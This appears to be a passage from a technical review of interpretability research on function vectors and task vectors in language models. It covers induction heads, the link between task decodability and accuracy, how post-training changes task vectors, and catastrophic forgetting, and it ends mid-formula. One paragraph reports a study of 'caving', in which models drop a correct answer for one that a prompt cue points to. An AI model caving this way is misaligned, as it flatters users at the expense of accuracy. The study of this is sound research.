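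Another weakness of the token-loss difference is that it can increase when a model gets worse. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* notes that, for most heads other than induction heads, removing the head appears to increase the difference. Some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge or from earlier text. A model that loses some of its general knowledge makes more errors early on, which leaves more for the later context to correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing a head raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.5 at the 50th token and from 2.6 to 2.9 at the 500th. The model's predictions are worse at both positions, but its token-loss difference has increased from 0.4 to 0.6.

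Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from the choice of measure. They may be right that the token-loss difference improves when induction heads form, but this doesn't imply that induction heads are responsible for few-shot learning in larger models. Model size matters too, because much of their detailed evidence came from networks with only one to three layers.

The choice of measure can't explain every conflict, however. Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot performance and still found that removing induction heads reduced it. Yin and Steinhardt found the same before they introduced exclusions, and they suggest that earlier studies had removed some heads that also worked as FV heads. Repeating Crosbie and Shutova's experiments on the same models while leaving the top FV heads intact could test this directly.

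### Decodability and accuracy in trained models

If task vectors matter for in-context learning, a model should do better on the tasks that it represents more distinctly. Han and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where tasks with higher decodability generally had higher accuracy in both the part-of-speech and bitwise-arithmetic sets. With ten examples per prompt, the activations for nouns, pronouns, AND and OR formed clear clusters. Those for adjectives, prepositions, XOR and XNOR overlapped with the Null class, in which the answers follow no rule.

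The correlation also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B, in three Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and in Mamba 8B, which is not a transformer. But it doesn't establish that better encoding causes better accuracy, because the same features of a task could make it easier both to recognise and to perform. For example, Han and colleagues suggest that the model may have had more practice with AND and OR because they are common in ordinary language.

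The arithmetic tasks may also differ in a simpler way, in how often the answer is 1. If the input digits are random, AND and NOR produce a 1 a quarter of the time, and OR and NAND three quarters of the time. XOR and XNOR produce equal numbers of 0s and 1s, just as random answers do. The proportion of 1s in the example answers would therefore be enough to distinguish the first four operators from the Null class, but not XOR or XNOR, even if the model had not worked out any of the rules.

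The same imbalance makes AND, NAND, OR and NOR easier to guess. Always answering "00000" would be correct for $(3/4)^5$, or about 24%, of AND prompts, while any fixed answer would be correct for only about 3% of XOR prompts. These four operators also show the clearest signs of encoding and decoding across the models that Han and colleagues tested. Digit frequencies can't distinguish AND from NOR, so they are unlikely to explain all of the decodability, but they could contribute to the correlation between decodability and accuracy.

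Partly computed answers could have a similar effect, because the prompts contain the real query. If the model is about to answer "she" or "they", its activations may cluster with those from other pronoun prompts because the answers are alike. Decodability would then be high partly because the model is answering correctly. Using a dummy query, as Hendel and colleagues did, would reduce this problem.

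Activation patching gives more direct evidence. Han and colleagues replaced a layer's output with its average for the correct task. Accuracy rose by up to about 14% on well-separated tasks, such as nouns, verbs, AND and OR, but by only about 2% on poorly separated tasks, such as adjectives, prepositions, XOR and XNOR. Patching in the average for the Null class lowered accuracy by up to about 15% on the well-separated tasks and about 6% on the poorly separated ones.

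These changes show that the later layers use the patched activations. The difference between the two groups is harder to interpret. For XOR, the average activation may carry too little information about the task for patching to help much, or it may identify the task well enough but the later layers can't compute XOR. The smaller loss from the Null patch may simply reflect the model's lower accuracy on these tasks before patching.

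If poor encoding limits accuracy, improving the encoding should raise accuracy. Han and colleagues improved it with a prompt that clarified the task. The prompt made parts of speech almost perfectly decodable but raised accuracy only modestly. On bitwise arithmetic, it raised average decodability to 0.90 and accuracy from 26.2% to 57.2%. Recognising the task seems to have been a major obstacle in arithmetic, while something else limited accuracy on parts of speech. However, the prompt may have helped with more than recognition, so better encoding may not account for the whole gain in arithmetic.

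All of this evidence comes from trained models. Decodability and accuracy also rise together during OLMo-7B's pretraining, but the same alternative explanations apply, and that experiment did not include activation patching at the intermediate checkpoints.

### The order in which models learn tasks

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn tasks with similar vectors at similar times. Of its 91 tasks, 53 are simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combine simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

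They first compared the order in which ten models learned the tasks. The models came from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 would mean identical orders.

The models first learned copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to, then changing the case of letters, then plurals and verb forms, then translation. This order broadly fits the idea that early gains in few-shot accuracy come from tasks that induction heads can help with, while tasks typical of function vectors improve later. But Liu and colleagues used only about 20 checkpoints per model, spaced roughly 15 to 50 billion tokens apart. In Pythia, function vector heads appear after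 about 34 billion tokens, so there are too few early checkpoints to determine which tasks the models learned before that.

The agreement between models also depends on using a fixed accuracy threshold. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached half or 80% of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to 0.53 and 0.50, respectively. They suggest that a weak model can pass a relative threshold early without being able to do the task. For example, a model whose best accuracy on translation is 20% needs only 10% to reach half.

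But fixed thresholds can make the orders look more alike than they are. Tasks that a model never learns share last place, so two models that fail at the same hard tasks will have more strongly correlated orders. The result is therefore good evidence that the same tasks are hard for different models, but weaker evidence that the models begin learning tasks in the same order.

### Predicting learning curves from task vectors

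Liu and colleagues then predicted how accuracy on a combined task changes over training without using that task's own learning curve. For each held-out task $c$, they computed its similarity to the other tasks' vectors and predicted its accuracy at step $t$ as

$$\hat a_c(t) = k_c^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y_t$$

Here $y_t$ lists the other tasks' accuracies at step $t$, $k_c$ lists those tasks' similarities to task $c$, and $K$ contains the other tasks' similarities to one another. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the fit from becoming too sensitive to small differences. In effect, the prediction is a weighted sum of the other tasks' learning curves, with weights that depend on how similar the task vectors are.

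The results below are for nine models and 26 held-out tasks. Averages are over the nine models, and error is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Curves available for prediction | Average $R^2$ | Range of $R^2$ | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other tasks | 0.75 | 0.68–0.84 | 0.11 |
| Simple tasks only | 0.69 | 0.49–0.86 | 0.24 |

With only simple tasks available, the error increased in every model and more than doubled on average. The fall in $R^2$ is much smaller because Liu and colleagues calculate it as the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, which depends on the curves' shapes but not their levels. If actual accuracy rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the predicted curve has the same shape but rises from 0.1 to 0.4, $R^2$ is still 1. In OLMo-2 13B, $R^2$ rose from 0.84 to 0.86 when only simple tasks were available, even though the error rose from 0.10 to 0.24.

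The vectors of simple tasks therefore help predict when a combined task improves, but not how well the model performs it. One likely reason is that a combined task is usually harder than its parts. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task passed the threshold no earlier than the tasks it was built from. Other combined tasks share this added difficulty, so their curves are better predictors.

They may also be almost the same task. Translating a French word into English capitals and translating it into lower-case English both depend mainly on knowing the translation, so their learning curves would be alike whether or not the model represented them with similar vectors. Both conditions in the table use vector similarity, so they don't show how much it improves the predictions. Comparing the predictions with a plain average of the other curves, or with weights based on the components that tasks share,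 would help to measure this.

The timing of the extraction is a bigger problem for any claim about how the vectors form. Liu and colleagues don't state which checkpoint the vectors come from. They extract vectors only from prompts that the model answers correctly, so they can't get one for a task until the model answers some of its prompts correctly. If the vectors come from a late checkpoint, their similarity shows how the model organises the tasks after learning them, but not whether the vectors formed before, during or after the rise in accuracy.

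This also limits the method's use for forecasting. The method needs the held-out task's vector, though not its accuracy at every checkpoint, and getting the vector requires running the task on a model that can already do it. Predicting future learning would require vectors from an early checkpoint and accuracies from later ones.

Nor are most of these vectors function vectors in the usual sense. In eight of the nine models, Liu and colleagues used the average hidden state at the last token. Only for OLMo-2 13B did they add up the outputs of heads with a large causal effect. They chose the method and layer for each model using three criteria:

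- whether different prompts for the same task gave similar vectors
- whether different tasks gave distinct vectors
- whether a combined task's vector could be reconstructed from the vectors of its parts

None of these criteria tests whether inserting a vector into a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task. An average hidden state can also reflect the language or capitalisation of the answer, and these features alone could make related tasks look similar. The third criterion favours layers where the vectors reflect how the tasks were constructed. The findings link the organisation of a model's activations to its learning history, but they don't show that task vectors cause the model to learn some tasks before others.

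### When in-context learning fades

In-context learning can decline as training continues. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and a query, and three of the eight showed the same character as the query. The network could copy the label from those three images or memorise it, since each character kept the same label throughout training. To test for in-context learning, the researchers gave two characters new labels at random. Accuracy on this test rose, then fell as the network came to rely on memorised labels, even though its training loss continued to improve. Making the network deeper did not reliably prevent the decline. Adding more characters slowed it, and penalising large weights appeared to stop it.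 The decline happened without any change in the training data, unlike the loss of in-context ability after fine-tuning.

The accuracy curves from Singh and colleagues don't show what happens to task vectors during such a decline. Their test may not even require task vectors, since the network can solve it by finding a matching character and copying its label. The Pythia checkpoints don't show what happens either, because few-shot accuracy and FV scores were both still rising when training ended. A better test would use a small network that forms a task vector and later stops using the examples in its prompt. If the task became harder to decode as accuracy fell, the network would be losing its encoding of the task. If the task stayed easy to decode, inserting vectors from before the decline would show whether the later layers could still respond to them.

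## What instruction tuning and other fine-tuning do to task vectors

Most people use language models that have had post-training, which is further training after pretraining. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning on instructions paired with desired responses. Many developers then add preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from a score for each response. A post-trained model reliably answers "Name the capital of Peru" without any examples. Post-training may or may not have changed its task vectors.

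### What could change

Fine-tuning might teach a model to produce an existing task vector from a new kind of prompt. For example, a base model, which has had only pretraining, might produce its "capital of" vector after a few examples but not after an instruction. If fine-tuning teaches it to produce the same vector after an instruction too, vectors extracted from instructions should become more similar to those from examples, and the same attention heads should carry both.

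Fine-tuning could also alter the vector by changing its direction or which heads produce it. Scoring all the heads before and after fine-tuning, instead of following a fixed set, would show this.

Or the vector could stay as it was while the later layers respond to it differently. To find out, a researcher has to put the same vector into both versions of the model. Suppose a vector from the base model gives 40% accuracy when inserted into the base model, and a vector from the tuned model gives 80% in the tuned model. The two mixed combinations then tell the explanations apart:

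| Vector from | Inserted into | If only the vector changed | If only the response changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 40% | 40% |
| Base | Tuned | 40% | 80% |
| Tuned | Base | 80% | 40% |
| Tuned | Tuned | 80% | 80% |

If both mixed combinations did badly, the vector and the later layers would probably have changed together, so that each version of the model worked only with its own vectors.

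### Tuning the early layers or the late ones

Han and colleagues tested their encoding-decoding account by fine-tuning only the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B in one experiment and only the last ten in another. The model has 32 layers, and its activations separate the tasks best at layer 15 for parts of speech and layer 13 for bitwise arithmetic. The table gives average decodability and accuracy with four examples per prompt, along with the results for the task-clarifying prompt, which changed no weights.

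| | Parts of speech: TD | Parts of speech: accuracy | Arithmetic: TD | Arithmetic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Clarifying prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Decodability was bound to stay the same after late-layer tuning, because layers 23 to 32 come after the layers that separate the tasks best, and changing a later layer doesn't affect the activations of earlier ones. The 40-point rise in arithmetic accuracy is more informative. Since the activations in the middle of the network were unchanged, the whole gain came from how the last ten layers used them.

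It is a little puzzling that a model can get two thirds of the arithmetic right when the operator can be decoded from its middle layers less than half the time. Decodability may understate how much information about the operator those layers contain. If most of the variation between activations comes from the query's digits, a weaker operator signal could be present without determining which activations are nearest neighbours. Alternatively, after tuning, attention heads in the last ten layers could use the examples to infer the operator again. Measuring decodability in those layers before and after tuning would help distinguish these explanations. Some of the gain may also come from learning to write five binary digits and stop, since an answer counts only if it matches exactly.

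Tuning the first ten layers worked better on both sets of tasks, by about 36 points on parts of speech and 24 on arithmetic. Han and colleagues think this challenges the common practice of adapting the last layers of a network. They attribute the gain to better encoding, and decodability did rise a lot.

The clarifying prompt makes that explanation look incomplete. On parts of speech, the prompt and the early-layer tuning produced nearly the same decodability, but the tuned model was twice as accurate. On arithmetic, the prompt produced slightly higher decodability, but the tuned model was 33 points more accurate. Good encoding is therefore not enough, and early-layer tuning must also have helped in some other way. For instance, a model has to identify adjectives to find the first one in a sentence, and the early layers may do part of this. However, if the prompt's wording differed between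 tasks, activations could cluster by wording, which would raise decodability without giving the later layers anything they could use.

In the early-layer experiment, layers 11 to 32 kept their original weights, and the model still reached 90% on arithmetic. Either the upper layers could already carry out most of the operators once the lower layers clearly encoded which one to apply, or the lower layers learned to do some of the arithmetic. Inserting the tuned model's average activation for an operator such as XOR into the original model would distinguish these explanations, because an average over many prompts encodes the operator but not the answer to any particular query.

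Han and colleagues designed this fine-tuning to compare layers within one model. Instruction tuning uses a broad mixture of requests and normally isn't restricted to certain layers, so the figures show how fine-tuning can change task vectors, but not how post-training usually changes them.

### Extracting a function vector from an instruction

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the function-vector method to prompts that state the task in words. They gave a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, examples of each of 50 tasks and had it write instructions, such as "Map country names to their capitals". For each model they studied, they kept the five best-performing instructions per task. They then averaged each attention head's output across 100 prompts, each made of an instruction and a query.

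Todd and colleagues' method of shuffling labels doesn't work for instructions, which have no labels. Davidson and colleagues instead replaced the instruction with random tokens that the model considered about as probable as the instruction, a piece of Wikipedia text, or an instruction for a different task. They then scored the heads in the usual way and averaged over the three versions, which mostly picked out the same heads. The instruction FV comes from the top 20 heads. The vector obtained from examples by the same procedure can be called the few-shot FV.

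When the researchers added instruction FVs a third of the way up the network, accuracy on prompts that contained only a query rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The same models reach about 83–85% with the actual instructions in the prompt, so the vector recovers a good part of the instructions' effect.

The effect of an instruction is also less concentrated than the effect of examples. In most of the models, the top 20 heads for examples score, on average, two to five times as high as the top 20 for instructions. This may be one reason why a sum over 20 heads captures less of an instruction's effect.

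### Whether instructions and examples use the same heads

Davidson and colleagues found that the two sets of 20 heads have seven heads in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. This is more than chance, since two random sets of that size would share less than one head on average. But most of the heads differ, whereas the sets should be nearly the same if an instruction simply led to the vector that examples produce.

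Davidson and colleagues also mixed the two procedures, taking the heads from one kind of prompt and the average outputs from the other. The mixed vectors all worked less well than the ordinary ones. In most comparisons, accuracy fell less when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples than the other way round. They conclude that the heads for instructions also play a minor part in learning from examples, whereas the heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

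Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, as you'd expect if they carried different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so part of the benefit comes from adding a larger vector rather than from extra information.

*Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues, 2026) compared the heads used for translating English words into different languages. In Llama-3.2-3B, seven of the top ten heads were the same for every language compared, and in two other models the numbers were eight and six. The overlap between instructions and examples, seven heads out of 20, is low by comparison. The comparison is rough, because Laiyk and colleagues ranked heads on one translation task at a time, while Davidson and colleagues averaged over many tasks.

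The form of a prompt can change a vector even when no instruction is involved. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) reports that function vectors (FVs) for the same concept are nearly perpendicular when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. A low similarity between an instruction FV and a few-shot FV is therefore weak evidence that instructions are special. The heads are better evidence, because replacing examples with an instruction changes most of them, while a change of format can leave them in place. When the researchers patched activations from one format into the other, the same FV heads ranked highest.

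However, different sets of heads can carry the same task. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) extracted instruction FVs from three instruction-tuned models, choosing heads either by the patching score or by layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the answer and divides the credit for it among the parts of the network. With the second method, they ranked heads by the credit for attending to the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". The two methods chose mostly different heads in the same model, and both sets produced working vectors. The heads chosen by relevance did better, by up to 19 percentage points, and only they gave meaningful results on translation and capitalisation when the same set of heads was used for all tasks.

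"Mostly different heads" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because two sets can differ about that much and still make the same model do the same task. The choice of selection method doesn't explain the difference that Davidson and colleagues found, since they used one method throughout. Anyone comparing heads before and after fine-tuning faces the same difficulty, and it would help to check first how much the list changes between two reasonable selection methods in one model.

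### Base and post-trained versions of the same model

Direct comparisons of task vectors before and after post-training are few. Studies of forgetting don't fill the gap, since they follow a model through a series of narrower tasks. The most detailed comparison comes from Davidson and colleagues, who ran the same tests on base and instruction-tuned versions of several models. Their results for two pairs were:

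| | Llama-3.2-3B, base | Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Llama-3.1-8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with ten examples | 75% | 79% | 82% | 85% |
| Accuracy with an instruction | 71% | 83% | 77% | 85% |
| Heads shared by instructions and examples | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Average score of the heads for examples | 0.014 | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Average score of the heads for instructions | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

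Instruction FVs worked much better in the tuned models than in the base models, and the scores of the heads behind them roughly doubled. In the base models, the heads that appeared only in the instruction list were, on average, several layers deeper than the heads for examples, but in the tuned models the two groups were at almost the same depth. The best layers for adding the two types of FV also moved closer together. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, they were layer 8 for few-shot FVs and layer 15 for instruction FVs, and in the tuned version, layer 14 was best for both.

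Davidson and colleagues conclude that post-training leaves the heads for examples unchanged and adds another way of inferring the task. If it had connected instructions to the existing mechanism for examples, the two lists should have come to share more heads, but they didn't. The outputs of the shared heads also didn't become more similar across the two kinds of prompt. Later layers could still treat both vectors alike, but a comparison of heads can't show that.

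Their claim that the heads for examples stay unchanged is less well supported. An equal number of shared heads doesn't mean that they are the same heads. A better test would count how many of the base model's top 20 heads remain in the top 20 after tuning. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average score of the heads for examples nearly doubled, which is hard to reconcile with no change. The increase could come from stronger heads, a stronger response to them, or a model that puts more probability on its first choice.

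The shift in emphasis from examples to instructions does not occur in every model either. In the two pairs above, the heads for examples lost some of their lead over the heads for instructions, but in Llama 2 7B the ratio between them stayed at 3.8, and in OLMo-2 7B it rose from 2.1 to 2.7.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on 12 tasks. Each vector was the difference between the average hidden states with and without examples, so it is a task vector but not a function vector in the sense used here. With the vector added, the tuned versions were more accurate than the base versions by an average of 21 percentage points for Llama, 9 for Gemma and 7 for Mistral.

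At least some of this difference doesn't come from the vector. Every prompt already named the task, as in "The capital of Peru is" or "What is the plural of dog?", and a tuned model may answer such prompts better even without a vector. Nadaf found correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 between accuracy with a vector and accuracy without one. It would be fairer to compare how much the vector improves accuracy in each version. Nadaf also extracted each vector from the model that received it, so the comparison can't show whether tuning produced a better vector or made the model respond more strongly to it.

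### Moving a vector from the tuned model to the base model

Davidson and colleagues made one of the two swaps that could separate them by adding instruction FVs from post-trained models to the corresponding base models. In Llama-3.1-8B, Llama 2 7B and OLMo-2 7B, accuracy rose substantially and came close to what the same vectors achieved in the post-trained models. In the two smaller Llama-3.2 models, the transferred vectors had almost no effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

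In the three models where the transfer worked, the later layers of the base model could evidently already respond to an instruction FV. The base model lacked a good vector, or a good way of producing one from an instruction. This matches the pattern in the earlier table for a change in the vector only.

Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the advantage of the tuned model's vectors. The main results use a fixed layer, a third of the way up, which is a poor choice for the instruction FVs of the base Llama-3.1-8B. A vector better suited to that layer would score higher even if it carried no more information. The vectors' length could also matter, since adding a vector twice helped in several cases and the tuned models' heads had larger effects. Rescaling the vectors to equal length and testing each at its best layer would control for both. Pham and colleagues avoided choosing a layer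 by putting each head's average output back in its own place in the network instead of adding the sum at one layer. This raised accuracy by up to 16 points, but they tested only tuned models.

The Llama-3.2 models don't fit the simple account. The base 3B model's own instruction FVs are reasonably effective, so its later layers can respond to such vectors, but instruction FVs from the tuned version fail in the base model. Perhaps post-training changed the vectors and the later layers together in these models. Davidson and colleagues note that both models are distilled, meaning that the models learned partly from the outputs of larger ones, but don't show that distillation is the cause.

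The experiment still lacks its other half, which is to put base-model vectors into tuned models. This test would be most useful with few-shot FVs. If a base model's "capital of" vector worked as well in the tuned model as in the base model, that would be good evidence that post-training leaves the existing mechanism intact, and much better evidence than a count of shared heads.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

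Evidence on the later stages of post-training is even thinner. Davidson and colleagues studied one model family, OLMo-2 7B, whose developers released a version after each training stage. They could extract few-shot FVs from all four versions. Instruction FVs became more effective after instruction tuning and again after preference training, but the final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

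The models' ability to follow the instructions barely changed over the same stages. Accuracy with the five best instructions was 82% in the base model, 84% after instruction tuning, 83% after preference training and 84% at the end. Better instruction-following therefore can't fully explain why the vector's effect grew. The base model could already follow the instructions, but apparently in a way that 20 heads and one added vector captured less well.

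This also complicates a broader claim by Davidson and colleagues, that models can learn from examples after pretraining alone but need post-training to follow instructions. The OLMo-2 base model scored 82% with instructions and 73% with ten examples. The instructions were the best five from a large pool, which raises every model's score and probably raises base models' scores most. Still, on simple tasks like these, a well-chosen instruction works before any post-training.

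One run of one model, tested on tasks with very short answers, can't establish what preference training or reinforcement learning does in general. The order of the stages is also fixed, so the small effect of reinforcement learning might mean only that the earlier stages left little room for improvement.

### Evidence from related behaviours

Studies of other behaviours give some support to the idea that post-training uses machinery built during pretraining. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines caving, in which a model gives up the correct answer for one that a cue in the prompt points to. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B already has the attention heads involved, but rarely caves when the question comes in chat format. Fine-tuning it on about 200 ordinary assistant dialogues without such cues made it cave at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Intervening on the same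 eight heads undid 37% to 58% of the changed answers.

The researchers also made the base model cave more often without training it. Placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised its rate of caving from 0.22 to 0.69, on questions where a post-trained model caves. In another test, they averaged the difference between the tuned and base models' activations at one early layer and added it to the base model, which then caved at a rate of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the tuned model. As with the transferred instruction FVs, the base model's later layers needed only the right input to produce the behavior. But the added vector makes the model act as it does in a chat and doesn't specify which task to perform, so it is only loosely comparable to a task vector.

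Fine-tuning may also change how strongly a model responds to a task vector. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studies directions in activation space that switch a model from one software tool to another. Replacing an activation shifted the output scores more in instruction-tuned models than in base models. The tuned models' directions also pointed 1.5 to 1.9 times as strongly towards the name of the chosen tool at the last layer used. Each model received directions computed from its own activations, so the larger shift could come from the directions, the later layers, or both.

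## Function vectors as a diagnosis of catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities after training on new tasks. A company might fine-tune a chat model to summarise meetings and then find that it does much worse on common-sense questions. The new training may have erased the old skill from the model's weights, or the skill may still be there but its usual prompts no longer trigger it. In the second case, a better prompt or a small intervention could bring the skill back, whereas the model would have to relearn an erased skill.

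Separating task encoding from task decoding can distinguish the two cases. Let $x$ be the whole prompt, $y$ the answer and $\theta$ the task, which the function vector represents. Encoding is $P(\theta \mid x)$, the probability that the prompt triggers a given task, and decoding is $P(y \mid x, \theta)$, the probability of an answer when that task is active. Fine-tuning changes $P(\theta \mid x)$ if it leaves a skill untriggered, and $P(y \mid x, \theta)$ if it erases the skill. In the invented example below, a model answers multiple-choice questions with four options and guesses whenever the prompt triggers the wrong task.

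| | Before tuning | Skill untriggered | Skill erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the prompt triggers the right task | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy when it does | 60% | 60% | 33% |
| Accuracy when it doesn't | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Overall accuracy | 57% | 32% | 32% |
| Accuracy with the function vector inserted | 60% | 60% | 33% |

Both kinds of damage lower accuracy to 32%, so the test score doesn't show which one occurred. Inserting the function vector distinguishes them because it sets $\theta$ directly, so only $P(y \mid x, \theta)$ can still limit the score.

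### From task inference to instruction vectors

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed the task-inference hypothesis in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). Under this hypothesis, a model has procedures for many tasks, and forgetting comes from conflict between them. The 2024 paper's key result is that a different prompt can restore capabilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed, according to the summary in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026). A prompt doesn't change the weights, so any skill it restores must have survived fine-tuning. But this doesn't show which part of the network had stopped using the skill.

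Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, looked for the change inside the network. They took six tasks from TRACE, a benchmark for studying forgetting, and trained Llama2-7B-chat on them in a row. The tasks ranged from judging opinions in Chinese posts to completing Python code. They gave the model questions from general tests in two forms. In the knowledge form, the model continued a statement such as "The capital city of Japan is". In the instruction form, it had to pick the right option from a numbered list. By the end of training, average accuracy had fallen by 10.24 points in the instruction form but risen by 1.93 points in the knowledge form. The model had apparently kept the facts but become worse at following the instruction.

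Worked examples didn't help. When Jiang and colleagues added them to the prompt, accuracy fell by a further 14.67 points on average.

The instruction vector is a function vector under another name. It is built from ten heads, using prompts that contain an instruction and ten examples. After the TRACE training, the model scored 3% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, without examples and 15% with ten. Adding the original model's vector raised the score to 49%, and adding a vector from the tuned model itself raised it to 47%.

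The 47% is the more surprising figure. The tuned model could still produce an effective vector from prompts with ten examples, and its later layers could still use it, yet it answered only 15% of such prompts correctly. This may be because Jiang and colleagues averaged only over prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the vector came from cases where it had recognised the task. Or the heads may still have sent the right signal on most prompts, but too weakly to override what the model had learned since. In that case, adding a whole extra vector would have made the signal strong enough.

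CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so guessing would score 20%, and a model that starts at 3% has probably stopped giving valid answers in most cases. The vector may therefore have led the model to pick an option again, which let it show common sense it had never lost. This still counts as recovering an untriggered skill, but a narrower one than the ability to reason about everyday situations.

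### Four models and six sequences of tasks

In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) extended the 2024 experiments from one model to four: Llama2-7b-chat, Llama2-13b-chat, Llama3-8b-chat and Mistral-7b-instruct. They built six training sequences from SuperNI, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. Two sequences contained classification tasks, two contained text-generation tasks, and two mixed both. Each sequence had five tasks, with about 1,000 training examples per task and ten passes over the data. They trained Llama2-13b-chat on only three of the sequences.

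They fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to some of them. After each sequence, they tested the models on four general tests:

- HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text from four options
- CommonsenseQA
- Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, scored by overlap with a reference answer
- Object Count, in which the model counts the objects in a list

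The table shows how far the average score over these tests changed, first without examples in the prompt and then with five.

| Training sequence | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b | Mistral-7b | Llama2-13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification 1 | −4.5 / −19.6 | −5.2 / −8.6 | −0.7 / −5.9 | +2.4 / −4.9 |
| Classification 2 | +1.7 / −1.0 | −0.1 / −5.5 | +10.3 / −2.6 | not tested |
| Generation 1 | −3.3 / −9.5 | −10.7 / −16.3 | −5.2 / −12.7 | −5.1 / −12.2 |
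| Generation 2 | −7.8 / −21.5 | −15.3 / −18.7 | −1.3 / −21.8 | not tested |
| Mixed 1 | −3.4 / −12.9 | −10.2 / −12.8 | −1.2 / −8.3 | +4.7 / −4.7 |
| Mixed 2 | +1.7 / −12.3 | −0.1 / −14.1 | +2.4 / −4.9 | not tested |

The clearest pattern is the loss of in-context ability. The five-shot average fell in all 21 runs and always did worse than the average without examples, which rose in six. Some of those rises come from models learning to answer in the expected form. Before tuning, Mistral scored 5% on Object Count without examples and 38% with five, so it could count better than the first score suggests. After the second classification sequence, it scored 37% without examples, and this improvement accounts for most of its 10.3-point average gain.

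Jiang and colleagues conclude that learning to generate text causes more forgetting than learning to classify. This holds in six of the seven comparisons between matching sequences, the exception being Llama2-7b on the first pair. The names of the sequences are broader than their contents. The first classification sequence contains five sentiment-analysis tasks, mostly on reviews, and the first generation sequence five summarisation tasks.

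Some scores also recovered without retraining on the test. While Llama2-7b-chat was learning to summarise, its Object Count score fell to 67% of its original value after the second task, then rose to 122% after the fourth. Summarising texts is unlikely to have taught the model to count again, so the ability had probably survived the early drop.

### One model, one test, with and without examples

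Forgetting can be much worse when the prompt includes examples. Before tuning, Llama2-7b-chat scored 57.89% on HellaSwag without examples and 58.95% with five. After the first classification sequence, which trained it to judge sentiment on five datasets, it scored 47.37% without examples and 24.21% with five, which is about chance. The paper's text gives the drop without examples as 8.94 points, but that figure matches the summarisation sequence. The drop in the results table is 10.52 points.

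Jiang and colleagues cut each test to 190 questions, so the tuned model answered about 90 correctly when it saw only the question and 46 when it also saw five solved ones. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model still had what it needed to choose a sensible continuation for at least those 90 questions, and the examples kept it from using this on many of them. This is good evidence against erasure, and it doesn't depend on function vectors.

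However, it concerns only the skill of choosing a continuation, which HellaSwag tests and which is untriggered rather than lost. Fine-tuning may also have erased a different skill, learning from examples in the prompt. A change in $P(\theta \mid x)$ doesn't show whether the attention heads that work out the task have lost that ability or now respond to something else in the prompt.

Jiang and colleagues favour the second possibility. They suggest that the model has overfitted and now links many kinds of prompt to the vector of the task it has just learned. The training format may have contributed, because each training prompt had an instruction and one input but no worked examples. A prompt with five worked examples is therefore unlike any prompt used in fine-tuning.

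Davidson and colleagues found that models rely on mostly different heads for instructions and examples. Fine-tuning could therefore disturb the heads that process examples while leaving those that process instructions largely intact, which may be another reason why scores with and without examples can diverge.

### How far a task's vector moves

To connect forgetting with function vectors, Jiang and colleagues extracted each general test's vector from the original model and again after each training task. They compared the two with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular:

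$$\cos\big(\theta^{0}_{\text{test}},\ \theta^{j}_{\text{test}}\big)$$

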